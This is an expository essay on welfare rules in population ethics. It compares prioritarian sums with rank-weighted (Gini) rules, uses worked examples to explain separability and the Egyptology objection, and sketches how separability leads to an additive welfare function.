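# Separability, Rank-Dependent Weighting and the Egyptology Objection

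## Two ways to give worse-off people more weight

A welfare rule ranks distributions of lifetime well-being from better to worse. A distribution lists one number for each person, measuring how well that person's life goes as a whole. Philosophers and economists use these rules to compare policies or possible futures. The hard cases are options that help some people and harm others.

The simplest welfare rule is the utilitarian one, which adds up everyone's well-being. A unit of well-being counts the same whoever receives it, so moving a unit from a miserable person to a contented one leaves the total unchanged. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and there are two main ways to build that into a rule. A prioritarian rule gives a gain more weight the lower the person's absolute level of well-being. A rank-weighted rule bases the weight on the person's place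 in the order from worst off to best off, with more weight for those nearer the bottom.

The two approaches sound alike and often lead to the same choice. But a person's rank depends on who else exists and how well off they are, so under a rank-weighted rule, which of two options is better can depend on people the choice does not affect, including people long dead. Critics raise the Egyptology objection, which is that the welfare of ancient Egyptians should not bear on present choices.

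### What the two families share

Both families satisfy three basic axioms. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, so if Ann and Bob trade places, the distribution is exactly as good as before. Under the Pareto principle, one distribution is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under the transfer principle, which economists also call Pigou-Dalton, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person without reversing their order does not make the distribution worse.

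The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states a stronger form of the transfer principle, on which a transfer that narrows the gap between two people makes things better. In its example, four people start at 10, 2, 25 and 5, and moving three units from the first to the second leaves them at 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total stays at 42, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Utilitarianism therefore satisfies the weak form of the principle but violates the strong one. Prioritarian rules count the transfer as an improvement, and so do rank-weighted rules whose weights fall at every step up the ranking.

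### The prioritarian formula

A prioritarian rule puts each person's well-being through a function g and adds up the results:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here w₁, …, wₙ are the well-being levels of the n people. The function must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, if the function is the square root, raising a person's well-being from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to its square root, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. "Prioritarian" refers to a family of rules, one for each function of this kind, and a more concave function gives stronger priority to the worse off.

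A person's contribution to the sum depends only on her own level. Under the square-root rule, raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the sum, whether she is the worst-off person alive or the best-off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit set off the debate about this view, which he called "the Priority View", with his 1991 Lindley Lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few philosophers and economists had discussed the idea before him. Parfit used Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who must choose between a suburb, which is better for their healthy child, and a city, where their second child can get treatment for a serious condition. He put the well-being of the healthy child and the second child at 25 and 9 in the suburb, and at 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30, but Parfit proposed the Priority View as a reason to choose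 the city that doesn't appeal to the value of equality.

On his numbers, the city comes out ahead only if the priority for worse-off people is rather strong. With a square-root function, the suburb still scores higher, 8.00 to 7.63. A more sharply curved function, such as minus one divided by well-being, puts the city very slightly ahead.

### The rank-weighted formula

A rank-weighted rule starts by sorting people from worst off to best off. It then multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that belongs to the position and adds up the products:

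W = λ₁w₍₁₎ + λ₂w₍₂₎ + … + λₙw₍ₙ₎

The bracketed subscripts order well-being levels from lowest to highest, so w₍₁₎ is the lowest level in the population and w₍ₙ₎ the highest. The weights are positive and decrease from the lowest place to the highest, so λ₁ is larger than λ₂, and so on. If two people tie, their order does not affect the sum. The sum uses well-being levels directly, without applying a concave function to them.

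The family has several names. *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 2001), a survey of the economic theory, calls it weighted rank utilitarianism and reserves "generalised Gini" for the rules whose weights never rise with rank. This definition is looser than the one above because it allows neighbouring weights to be equal and upper ranks to have zero weight. It therefore includes utilitarianism, where every weight is the same, and maximin, where all the weight falls on the worst-off person.

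These rules came out of the measurement of inequality. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, developed a class in which one number, δ, fixes all the weights. Among n people, the kth from the bottom gets the weight (n − k + 1)^δ − (n − k)^δ. When δ is 1, all weights equal 1 and the rule is utilitarian. For three people, setting δ to 2 gives the weights 5, 3 and 1, and setting it to 3 gives the much steeper 19, 7 and 1. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, introduced the general family that includes this class.

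In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends rank weights as the right way to give priority to the worse off and calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. She illustrates it with three people whose well-being levels are 100, 200 and 300, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off. The weighted sum is 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400. If all three had 200, it would be 1,800. Total well-being is 600 in both cases, but the equal distribution is better on this view.

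The weights 5, 3 and 1 are those of the Gini rule for a population of three. From best off to worst off, the rule's weights are proportional to the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The rule is named after the Gini index, a familiar measure of inequality. Its weighted sum, divided by the sum of the weights, equals average well-being times one minus the Gini index.

For three people the proof takes a few lines. Call the levels l, m and h, from lowest to highest, and their average μ. The Gini index G is the average gap between two people, taken over all ordered pairs (including each person paired with herself), divided by twice the average level. The three gaps are m − l, h − m and h − l, which add up to 2(h − l). Each gap turns up twice among the nine ordered pairs, so the average gap is 4(h − l)/9, and

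G = 2(h − l) / 9μ

Multiplying the average by one minus this index gives

μ(1 − G) = μ − 2(h − l)/9 = (3l + 3m + 3h − 2h + 2l)/9 = (5l + 3m + h)/9

In Buchak's example the average is 200 and the Gini index is 2/9, so the value is 200 × 7/9, or about 156. Dividing the weighted sum, 1,400, by 9 gives the same result.

Buchak gives a second way of calculating the total, in layers. Everyone has at least 100, and that layer counts in full. The top two-thirds have another 100, which is weighted by 4/9. The top third has a further 100, which is weighted by 1/9. The layers add up to the same 156. An advantage counts for less as the group that enjoys it gets smaller and better off.

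### Ann, Bob and Cleo

Under option A, Ann has 4 units of well-being and Bob has 10. Under option B, Ann has 5 and Bob has 8. Choosing B over A therefore gives Ann one more unit and Bob two fewer. A third person, Cleo, is an unaffected person, meaning that she exists under both options and has the same well-being in each.

Suppose first that Cleo has 0. She is the worst off under both options, so her weight is 5, Ann's is 3 and Bob's is 1.

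- Option A: 5 × 0 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 22
- Option B: 5 × 0 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 8 = 23

So B is better. Now suppose Cleo has 20 instead. She is the best off under both options, so her weight is 1. Ann is now the worst off, with a weight of 5, and Bob has a weight of 3.

- Option A: 5 × 4 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 70
- Option B: 5 × 5 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 20 = 69

This time A is better, although Ann and Bob face the same choice as before. Cleo's level has changed how much weight the rule gives Ann relative to Bob. B gives Ann one unit more than A does and Bob two units less, so B is better when Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's. Ann's weight is three times Bob's when Cleo is at the bottom, but only five-thirds of his when Cleo is at the top.

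The same reversal can be explained using the Gini index. By the algebra above, the weighted sum equals three times total well-being minus twice the gap between the highest and the lowest person. Option B lowers the total by one unit whatever Cleo has, which lowers the weighted sum by 3. If Cleo has 0, B also narrows the gap from 10 to 8, which adds 4, so the weighted sum rises by 1. If she has 20, the gap narrows only from 16 to 15, which adds 2, so the weighted sum falls by 1.

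With square roots, Ann and Bob together contribute 2 + 3.16 = 5.16 in option A and 2.24 + 2.83 = 5.06 in option B. Cleo adds nothing to either sum if she has 0, and 4.47 to both if she has 20, so option A leads by 0.10 in each case.

| Cleo's well-being | Weights 5, 3, 1: option A | Weights 5, 3, 1: option B | Square roots: option A | Square roots: option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | **23** | **5.16** | 5.06 |
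| 6 | 48 | **51** | **7.61** | 7.51 |
| 15 | **65** | 64 | **9.04** | 8.94 |
| 20 | **70** | 69 | **9.63** | 9.54 |

A different concave function can give a different answer about Ann and Bob. The logarithm makes the options equal, because 4 × 10 and 5 × 8 are both 40, and minus one divided by well-being ranks B higher. But once the function is fixed, Cleo's level cannot change the answer (these two functions apply only if her level is above zero).

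The prioritarian answer does depend on where the zero of the scale lies. If Cleo is at 20 and we subtract 4 from everyone's number, Ann and Bob have 0 and 6 under option A, and 1 and 4 under option B. Their square roots now add up to 2.45 under A and 3.00 under B, so B now ranks above A. With the weights 5, 3 and 1, the same subtraction lowers both sums by 36, so their order doesn't change. Applying the square-root rule therefore requires knowing which life counts as a zero. The rank-weighted rule requires only that levels and differences be comparable from person to person.

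### Separability and two related conditions

Rank-weighted and prioritarian rules can both be written as penalising inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any anonymous, Paretian ranking can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, provided that it satisfies the strong transfer principle and has no sudden jumps (small enough changes in people's levels never overturn a strict ranking). Both kinds of rule meet these conditions. However they are written, they still differ in whether Cleo's level matters, as the table shows.

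Separability is the condition that the ranking of two options never depends on the well-being of unaffected people. Every prioritarian rule satisfies it, because Cleo's term g(w) appears in both sums and cancels. The Gini rule violates it, as the move from 0 to 20 showed.

Any other set of falling weights would have the same problem. If Ann is worse off than Bob and Cleo is better off than both, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is λ₁/λ₂. If Cleo is between them, the ratio is λ₁/λ₃, which is larger because λ₃ is smaller than λ₂. There is always some possible trade between Ann and Bob whose terms fall between those two ratios, and the verdict on that trade depends on Cleo's position.

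A rule can sort people by rank without violating separability. Leximin, for example, chooses the option that is better for the worst off, or, if they tie, for the next worst off, and so on. It compares people place by place, but it favours option B however well off Cleo is, because she only adds a tie, which the rule skips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists leximin as separable. Leximin achieves separability by giving the worse off absolute priority, so no loss to Bob could outweigh Ann's gain as long as he stayed above her.

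Existence independence concerns whether Cleo exists, not her level. It requires that the ranking of two options never depend on whether unaffected people exist. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) states the condition for whole populations. Let X and Y be two populations, and let Z be a "background population", a third group that exists either way. Then X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. The paper uses "separable" for this condition, so the two ideas can be easy to confuse across papers.

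The prioritarian sum satisfies existence independence by the same cancellation as before, but the Gini rule violates it. If only Ann and Bob exist, their weights are 3 and 1, and option B wins by 23 to 22. If Cleo also exists, at 20, option A wins.

A rule that satisfies existence independence also satisfies separability when the same people exist under both options. If adding Cleo at 0 never alters a ranking, and adding her at 20 never does either, then moving her from 0 to 20 cannot alter one. But a rule can be separable in these cases and still violate existence independence. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being, is separable when the options contain the same people, because it then gives the same ranking as total well-being. But creating an extra person at 5 raises the average if the existing people are all at 4, and lowers it if a large enough group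 at 8 also exists. Whether creating that person counts as better under the rule therefore depends on whether the group exists.

Ordered independence is weaker than separability. It requires an unaffected person's level to be irrelevant only when nobody's rank changes. If Cleo moves from 20 to 15, she is still the best off under both options, Ann is still the worst off, and A still wins, 65 to 64. If Cleo moves to 6 instead, she falls below Bob. His weight drops from 3 to 1 while Ann's stays at 5, and B wins, 51 to 48. Ordered independence permits this reversal because ranks have changed, but it rules out any reversal when Cleo moves only to 15.

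Every rank-weighted rule satisfies the condition. To state restricted properties of this sort, d'Aspremont and Gevers single out the distributions whose numbers already run from lowest to highest. Among these, a rank-weighted rule is an ordinary weighted sum in which each person keeps a fixed weight, so the unaffected person's term cancels as it does for a prioritarian.

The condition that nobody's rank changes must hold between the two options as well as when Cleo's level changes. Suppose that Cleo has 9.2. She is in the middle under option A, below Bob's 10, and at the top under option B, above his 8. Raising her to 9.8 changes nobody's rank within either option, but it changes which option is better. B wins by 58.2 to 57.6 before the change, and A wins by 59.4 to 58.8 after it. Cleo's well-being has a weight of three in A and one in B, so it no longer cancels. Ordered independence does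 not apply here, because Cleo is below Bob in A and above him in B.

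## The Egyptology objection and how it reaches rank-weighted rules

Even if Cleo is an Egyptian who died 4,000 years ago, the Gini rule still favours option B if she had 0 and option A if she had 20. Critics think a choice between Ann and Bob shouldn't depend on how much she had. Philosophers first made this complaint about average utilitarianism, where it concerns whether to have a child.

### From the Stone Age to ancient Egypt

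The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised the Egyptology objection in 1981 in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays. An essay by L. W. Sumner in that collection repeated a standard argument against average utilitarianism. Killing someone whose well-being is below average raises the average among the survivors. Some of the survivors then fall below the new average, so killing them raises it again. Parfit had answered this argument in an unpublished draft by taking the average over everyone who ever lives. A murdered person still counts in that average, but without the good years she would have had, so killing her normally lowers it.

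McMahan found the answer cogent, but it brings the whole of human history into the calculation. Whether someone should have a child today depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. McMahan could not see why that should be relevant. He allowed that a comparison between the child and her contemporaries might matter on grounds of equality, but thought inequality between people now and people in the remote past hardly matters.

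In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) changed the example to ancient Egypt. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, a new child is more likely to lower the average quality of all lives ever lived, so on the average view, having her is more likely to be bad. But Parfit wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children", and the objection takes its name from that remark.

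Parfit made the same point about the distant future. If people will live extremely well for many centuries, a child born today is more likely to lower the average. Leaving the dead out of the average therefore doesn't remove the problem, and it creates others. In a case Parfit called "How Only France Survives", a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and there is only enough antidote for the French, who are the best-off people in the world. The French end up slightly worse off than they would have been without the disease, and every other nation dies out. The average over present and future people rises because billions of good but less fortunate lives never begin.

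### A child and twelve Egyptians

Suppose eight people are alive today, each with a well-being of 6. Two of them could have a child whose well-being would be 5, and her birth would not affect anyone else's well-being. The only other people who have ever lived are twelve Egyptians.

If each Egyptian had 3, the average over everyone is 4.20 without the child and 4.24 with her. If each Egyptian had 8, the average is 7.20 without her and 7.10 with her. An average utilitarian must therefore say that having the child makes things better if the Egyptians lived badly and worse if they lived well, even though her life is the same in both cases.

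The number of Egyptians matters too. If there were only two, still at 3 each, the average would be 5.40 without the child and 5.36 with her, so having her would make things worse. With four Egyptians, the average would be exactly 5 and she would make no difference. With more than four, she would raise it. In general, a new person raises the average if her well-being is above the average of everyone else, and lowers it if her well-being is below.

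### Existence and level

This example raises two complaints. The first is that the couple's decision shouldn't depend on whether there were two Egyptians, twelve, or none. The second is that, given that there were twelve, it shouldn't depend on whether they were at level 3 or 8. Existence independence rules out the dependence on numbers, and separability rules out the dependence on levels.

Average utilitarianism is open to these complaints only when the options contain different numbers of people. The choice between Ann and Bob brings nobody into existence, so option A, which has the higher total, also has the higher average no matter who else has lived. An average utilitarian dividing medicine among living patients can ignore the ancient Egyptians, provided the division doesn't affect who will be born.

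Under the Gini rule, changing an Egyptian's welfare level can change Ann's rank or Bob's, and with it the weight on their gains and losses. The complaint about the Egyptians' welfare levels therefore applies to taxes, health care and any other decision that benefits some living people and harms others. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection to McMahan and Parfit and argue that, broadly, non-separable rules are open to it. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, notes that some versions of egalitarianism have similar implications.

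The Egyptians have a more limited effect under the Gini rule than under average utilitarianism, where they determine whether adding the child is good or bad. Under the Gini rule, a gain for Ann is good and a loss for Bob is bad, whatever happened in Egypt. Because the rule satisfies the strong transfer principle, moving one unit from Bob to Ann without reversing their order is also always an improvement. The Egyptians can affect the answer only when Bob stands to lose more than Ann would gain, or to gain more than she would lose. These are the cases in which helping the worse-off person lowers the total, and on which people who favour priority for the worse off most often disagree about how much priority to give.

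### Which unaffected people matter under the Gini rule

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, assigns the Gini rule's odd-numbered weights from the best-off person down, so someone with m people better off than her has a weight of 2m + 1, however many people are worse off.

Let a be the number of people better off than Ann, and b the number better off than Bob. Ann is worse off than Bob, so a is larger than b. The ratio of her weight to his is

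(2a + 1) / (2b + 1) = 1 + 2(a − b) / (2b + 1)

For a trade that leaves everyone's rank unchanged, this ratio is the most Bob can lose per unit Ann gains before the trade makes things worse. The difference a − b counts Bob and everyone between him and Ann.

Adding people who are worse off than both Ann and Bob changes neither a nor b, so the ratio stays the same. Adding people who are better off than both raises a and b by the same amount, so the ratio falls towards 1. Adding people between Ann and Bob raises a but not b, so the ratio can rise without limit.

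With only Ann and Bob, the weights are 3 and 1. Ten Egyptians at 1 would rank below both and leave the weights unchanged. Ten at 20 would rank above both and raise the weights to 23 and 21, a ratio of about 1.1. Ten at 6 would rank between them, raising Ann's weight to 23 and leaving Bob's at 1. Option B is better when the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is above 2, so it is better if the Egyptians were at 1 or 6, but not if they were at 20.

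So the Gini rule doesn't make every dead person relevant to every choice. If a dead person was worse off than everyone a policy affects would be under either option, then which option is better doesn't depend on whether that person's life was even worse, or on whether they lived at all. The existence complaint about these people therefore has no force against the Gini rule, at least in choices where nobody is created.

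This pattern depends on how a rule assigns its weights. In Donaldson and Weymark's class, a person's weight also depends only on how many people are better off than she is, so people at the bottom again make no difference. Under a rank-discounted rule, whose weights shrink by a constant factor at each step up the ranking, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's depends only on how many people are between them. Maximin, which puts all the weight on the worst-off person, is the opposite of the Gini rule in this respect. It ranks as equally good all options that leave everyone alive today better off than the worst-off Egyptian was.

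### Where 109 billion dead people would rank

There are about 8 billion people alive today. Suppose that Ann is at the 10th percentile of well-being among them and Bob is at the 50th. Then 7.2 billion living people are better off than Ann and 4 billion are better off than Bob. If the ranking includes only the living, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 7.2 to 4, or 1.8. (With numbers this large, the extra 1 in each weight makes no practical difference.)

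To include the dead, we need to know roughly how many there are. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117.0 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 8.0 billion were then alive. That leaves about 109 billion dead. The table shows how the ratio depends on where the dead rank.

| Where the dead rank | Better off than Ann (billions) | Better off than Bob (billions) | Ann's weight ÷ Bob's |
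|---|---|---|---|
| All below Ann | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.80 |
| All above Bob | 116.2 | 113.0 | 1.03 |
| All between Ann and Bob | 116.2 | 4.0 | 29.05 |
| 90% below Ann, 10% above Bob | 18.1 | 14.9 | 1.21 |
| 90% below Ann, 10% between them | 18.1 | 4.0 | 4.53 |

A programme that takes 1.5 small units of well-being from Bob for each one it gives to Ann makes things better if all the dead were worse off than Ann, but worse if they were all better off than Bob. (The units have to be small because a single percentile contains 80 million living people, and a large gain would move Ann past many of them.) A programme that takes 20 units from Bob for each one it gives to Ann would make things better only if more than two-thirds of the dead ranked between them and hardly any ranked above Bob.

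Weights that fall more steeply spread these results further apart. When Donaldson and Weymark's δ is 3, the ratio for populations of this size is very nearly the square of the ratio under the Gini rule, so the first three figures become about 3.2, 1.06 and 844.

It is hard to say which of the five rows is most likely, but there is some evidence. According to PRB, life expectancy at birth probably averaged only about 10 years for most of human history, so a great many people died as small children. If a short life usually contains less well-being than a long one, most of the dead would rank below Ann, who has survived childhood, and the ratio would be close to 1.8. But arguably a child who lived happily for three years was better off than an adult who suffered for fifty. The ranking depends on what makes a life go well as a whole, which demographic data can't settle.

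Knowing that 90% of the dead were worse off than Ann wouldn't be enough to work out the ratio. The last two rows of the table differ only in where the other 10% rank, yet the ratio is nearly four times as high in one as in the other. That 10% is almost 11 billion people, more than are alive today.

The total is also uncertain. PRB calls the calculation "part science and part art", since demographic data are missing for more than 99% of human existence. Its demographers start from two people in 190,000 BCE and assume a steady growth rate within each period. They think the result is more likely too low than too high. Doubling the number of dead people would not change the ratio if they all ranked below Ann, but would raise it from 29 to about 56 if they all ranked between her and Bob. PRB counts only humans, but Tarsney and Thomas also include past animals in the background population, and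 these outnumber dead humans by many orders of magnitude.

### Irrelevance, ignorance and arbitrariness

People who find these results absurd might think that the dead are morally irrelevant to the choice, that we cannot know how well off the dead were, or that the verdicts are arbitrary. One way to tell these objections apart is to imagine that we had perfect records of the lifetime well-being of everyone who has ever lived.

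The Gini rule is hard to apply to the whole of history because we lack the information it requires. McMahan called the average over everyone who ever lives unworkable because we could neither count all these people nor find out how they fared. He also considered the reply that every theory that judges acts by their consequences requires information we don't have. That is true, but a prioritarian choosing between options A and B needs to know only about Ann and Bob, while someone using the Gini rule also needs to know how many people in history were better off than each of them. Wilkinson argues that it is absurd for our decisions to be sensitive even to our uncertainty about distant events that are causally isolated from them.

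Perfect records would solve this problem, because anyone assessing a tax reform could look up how well off the Egyptians were and calculate the weights. But McMahan said that the average over everyone would be implausible even if the data were accessible.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to state precisely. McMahan directed it at attempts to make the average workable by leaving some people out. In his example, we can create either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. We have reliable information about 10,000 living people and about a million people from the recent past, all at 1. If the average covers only the living and the newcomers, it is 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller one, so the smaller group is better. If it also covers the million dead, it is 1.36 with the larger group and 1.05 with the smaller one, so the larger group is better.

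When the base is small, the larger group outnumbers it ten to one, so the average ends up close to 5, and it could not go above 5 however many such people were added. The smaller group is only a tenth the size of the base, but its members are well off enough to lift the average past 5. When the base is large, either group would be a small minority, and which one raises the average more depends roughly on how much the newcomers add in total. If the rule averaged over everyone we know about, a historian who discovered records of those million people would therefore reverse the decision.

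Perfect records would end reversals of that kind, because there would be no one left to discover. Even then, a rule that counts only the living would need a reason for drawing the line there. A rule that ranks everyone who ever lives draws no such line, and McMahan accepted that the corresponding version of the average escapes the charge of arbitrariness. If such a rule's verdicts still seem arbitrary, that must be because they depend on something that has no bearing on the choice, which is the irrelevance objection again.

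The complaint about irrelevance would still apply if we had perfect records. Suppose there are two possible histories, both fully known. In the first, 100 billion of the dead were worse off than Ann, 4 billion were between her and Bob, and 5 billion were better off than Bob. The ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is 1.8, the same as among the living alone. The second history differs only in that a billion of the 5 billion had somewhat harder lives, which puts them between Ann and Bob. The ratio is now about 2.03. A policy that takes 1.9 units from Bob for each unit it gives to Ann therefore makes things worse in the first history and better in the second. Both evaluations use complete information and count everyone, but a critic can still ask what those billion people have to do with Ann and Bob.

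The claim that the dead are morally irrelevant needs some care, because it would be strange to say that the Egyptians' happiness doesn't matter. Wilkinson grants that it matters morally, and objects only to letting it affect decisions that don't change it. A prioritarian can agree with both points. A history in which the Egyptians flourished has a higher sum, but their terms cancel when we compare options A and B.

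The Egyptians' irrelevance does not depend on their being dead. Wilkinson applies the same thought to events in distant galaxies that are unaffected by the choice and unrelated to it. Tarsney and colleagues, replying to a proposal to take averages within each generation, imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica who is deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians are alive at the same time, across an ocean that nobody can cross, and their welfare seems no more relevant to her decision than to ours.

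They think other unaffected people may be relevant. Their example is a rule that penalises inequality only between people in some morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. Such a rule might count against creating someone whose life would be barely good and much worse than her neighbours' lives. It violates separability, because the neighbours' well-being affects the verdict even though the choice doesn't affect them. One can reject that verdict, but it isn't implausible in the way the Egyptian verdict is. So accepting the Egyptology objection doesn't by itself commit someone to separability for all unaffected people.

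## The case for ignoring unaffected people

Defenders of separability have arguments that don't rely on intuitions about ancient Egypt. Some are about what gives one person's interests more weight than another's, and others are about what people can know when they choose between policies.

### Claims and comparisons

Parfit thought that benefits to badly off people matter more because of how badly off those people are in absolute terms. In an analogy quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The analogy illustrates the view but gives no reason to accept it, since someone who favours rank weights will deny that being badly off is like being short of air.

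Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, gives a fuller argument, using a framework from Thomas Nagel in which each person has a claim to whichever distribution is better for her. One distribution is more just than another if it accommodates these conflicting claims more fairly. When we move a unit from Bob to Ann, he loses what she gains, so only their levels can make one claim stronger than the other. If levels matter at all, they make Ann's claim stronger, and the transfer principle follows.

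Adler has also used claims to argue for separability. In the encyclopedia's account of the argument, Jia is better off in one outcome than in another. The strength of her claim plausibly depends on how much she would gain and how well off she would be without the gain. Anyone who rejects separability must also make it depend on how Jia compares with people the choice doesn't affect, and it is hard to find a positive reason for doing so. Other people's wealth might harm Jia, say by making her envious or reducing her political influence, but her claim already reflects any such harm, because the harm lowers her own well-being.

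This puts the burden of proof on defenders of rank weights, but doesn't show that they can't meet it. Unaffected people have no claims of their own in this framework, but it doesn't follow that their levels can't influence the strength of other people's claims. In a passage that Adler quotes, Nagel gives priority to people whose life prospects "put them at the bottom", and whether Jia is at the bottom depends on everyone else's level. Adler accepts separability but calls it "more contestable" than the transfer principle, and his 2013 paper defends only the transfer principle.

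### Judging a policy from the people it affects

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead. It requires that, at any date, the ranking of the options not depend on how well off earlier generations were. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, describe it as an important principle for choices that affect future generations.

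One attraction of a separable rule is that we can apply it without knowing how well off unaffected people are. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, point out how difficult it is to know the distribution of well-being in the distant past. An official who is confident that her decision won't change the lives of the dead, or of people on distant planets, doesn't need to estimate how those lives go. This also holds for uncertain choices if the rule for ranking them is separable too.

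A government could avoid the same trouble by applying a rank-weighted rule to living people only, but its plans would then be unstable, as Fleurbaey and colleagues note. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cleo are alive and that Cleo's lifetime well-being is 20. The Gini rule favours option A, so the government plans to carry it out next year. Cleo then dies, as everyone expected. With only Ann and Bob left in the ranking, the rule favours option B, and the government abandons its plan, although nothing has changed for either of the people it affects. Keeping Cleo in the ranking after her death would prevent the reversal, but the government would then have to keep records of the dead for ever. A separable rule avoids such reversals without those records.

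These are strong reasons to want a separable method of making decisions, but weaker reasons to think that a separable rule correctly describes which outcomes are better, because a correct rule might depend on facts that nobody can discover.

Fleurbaey and colleagues also mention a more principled argument, that everyone a decision affects, and no one else, should have a say in it. But a rank-weighted rule doesn't give Cleo a say in the ordinary sense. Neither option is better for her, so the rule doesn't promote her interests by choosing one. Her level only helps determine how Ann's and Bob's interests compare.

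### From the Egyptians to everyone

The Egyptology intuition is about remote strangers, but separability also covers unaffected neighbours, colleagues and siblings. Tarsney and colleagues describe full separability as the simplest way to avoid all objections like the Egyptology one. Perhaps a weaker condition would be enough, one that told us to ignore the ancient Egyptians but still let us consider unaffected neighbours.

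Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that, for an anonymous rule, ignoring the levels of the dead is no weaker a condition than ignoring the levels of all unaffected people, provided they bear no risk. The two are equivalent. To see why, suppose that Ann and Bob have a neighbour, Dora, who has 0, and that the only other person in history is an Egyptian who had 20. The choice between A and B affects neither Dora nor the Egyptian, and the rule ranks A above B.

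We now swap the levels of Dora and the Egyptian in both options, so that Dora has 20 and the Egyptian has 0. By anonymity, each option is as good as before, so A is still better. Raising the Egyptian to 15 in both options does not change the ranking, because his level is irrelevant. We then swap the two levels back, so that Dora has 15 and the Egyptian has 20. By anonymity, A is still better. Raising Dora from 0 to 15 therefore cannot change the ranking, although we assumed only that the Egyptian's level was irrelevant.

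Someone who thinks that neighbours matter in this way and Egyptians don't must therefore give up anonymity. The rule about trading partners that Tarsney and colleagues describe does this, since under that rule swapping the levels of a trading partner and a stranger can make things better or worse. Giving up anonymity is a respectable position about justice. Adler applies his principles within a "justice population", a group whose relations make it appropriate to call the distribution among them just or unjust, and he leaves open what those relations are. Giving up anonymity is harder to defend when judging how good a distribution is from an impartial point of view.

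A defender of rank weights who keeps anonymity and counts everyone who ever lives has to reject the intuition about the Egyptian. If she agrees that even one Egyptian's level of well-being is irrelevant to every choice that doesn't affect him, anonymity commits her to separability for everybody.

### Why separability leads to a sum

Separability sounds like a modest condition, but in combination with others it almost fixes the form of a welfare rule. Take a complete and transitive ranking of distributions for a fixed population of at least three people. Suppose it satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle, separability and continuity, which rules out sudden jumps. Then there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that one distribution is better than another exactly when it has the higher sum

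g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the result that links separability to sums.

The theorem requires at least three people because, with only two, separability adds nothing to the Pareto principle. If one of the two is unaffected, the Pareto principle ranks the options by what is better for the other. The Gini rule with weights of 3 and 1 is therefore separable for a population of Ann and Bob, although no sum of this kind reproduces its rankings.

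With three people, we can use one of them to measure changes for the other two. Suppose Ann and Cleo are both at 0. By anonymity, raising Ann to 1 is as good as raising Cleo to 1. Now suppose both are at 1, and Ann would have to rise to 4 to make up for Cleo's falling back to 0. Suppose also that if Ann started at 4, she would have to rise to 9 to make up for the same fall. Ann's moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are then all worth the same as Cleo's move from 0 to 1. Bob is unaffected in each comparison, so by separability the results don't depend on his level.

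By anonymity, the same questions about Bob have the same answers. We still have to show that any of Ann's steps is worth as much as any of Bob's, wherever on the scale they occur. Suppose Ann has 1 and the other two have 0. Raising Bob to 1 is as good as raising Cleo to 1, because Ann is unaffected and her level is irrelevant. Raising Cleo to 1 is as good as raising Ann from 1 to 4, because Bob is unaffected. So Bob's first step is worth as much as Ann's second.

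The same reasoning shows that every step has the same value, whoever takes it and wherever the others are, so the better distribution is the one with more steps in total. The value of g at a level is the number of steps needed to reach it. In this example, g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1, g(4) = 2 and g(9) = 3, which are the square roots of the levels. We can fill in the levels between these by starting with a smaller move for Cleo, and continuity ensures that the function has no gaps. Other answers to the questions would have given a different function.

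The Gini rule provides no such fixed measure. Suppose that Ann has 4 and Cleo falls from 1 to 0. With the weights 5, 3 and 1, Ann must gain 5/3 of a unit to offset this loss if Bob has 20, but 5 units if he has 2.

Nothing so far gives priority to the worse off, since the theorem allows g to be a straight line, which makes the rule utilitarian. The transfer principle restricts its shape. Let Ann have l and Bob a higher level h, and move d units from him to her without reversing their order. Everyone else's terms cancel, so on the strong form of the principle

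g(l + d) − g(l) > g(h) − g(h − d)

The left side is what the d units add to the sum when Ann gets them, and the right side is what they subtract when Bob loses them. Since this must hold at all levels, equal gains add less the better off a person is, and the function is strictly concave.

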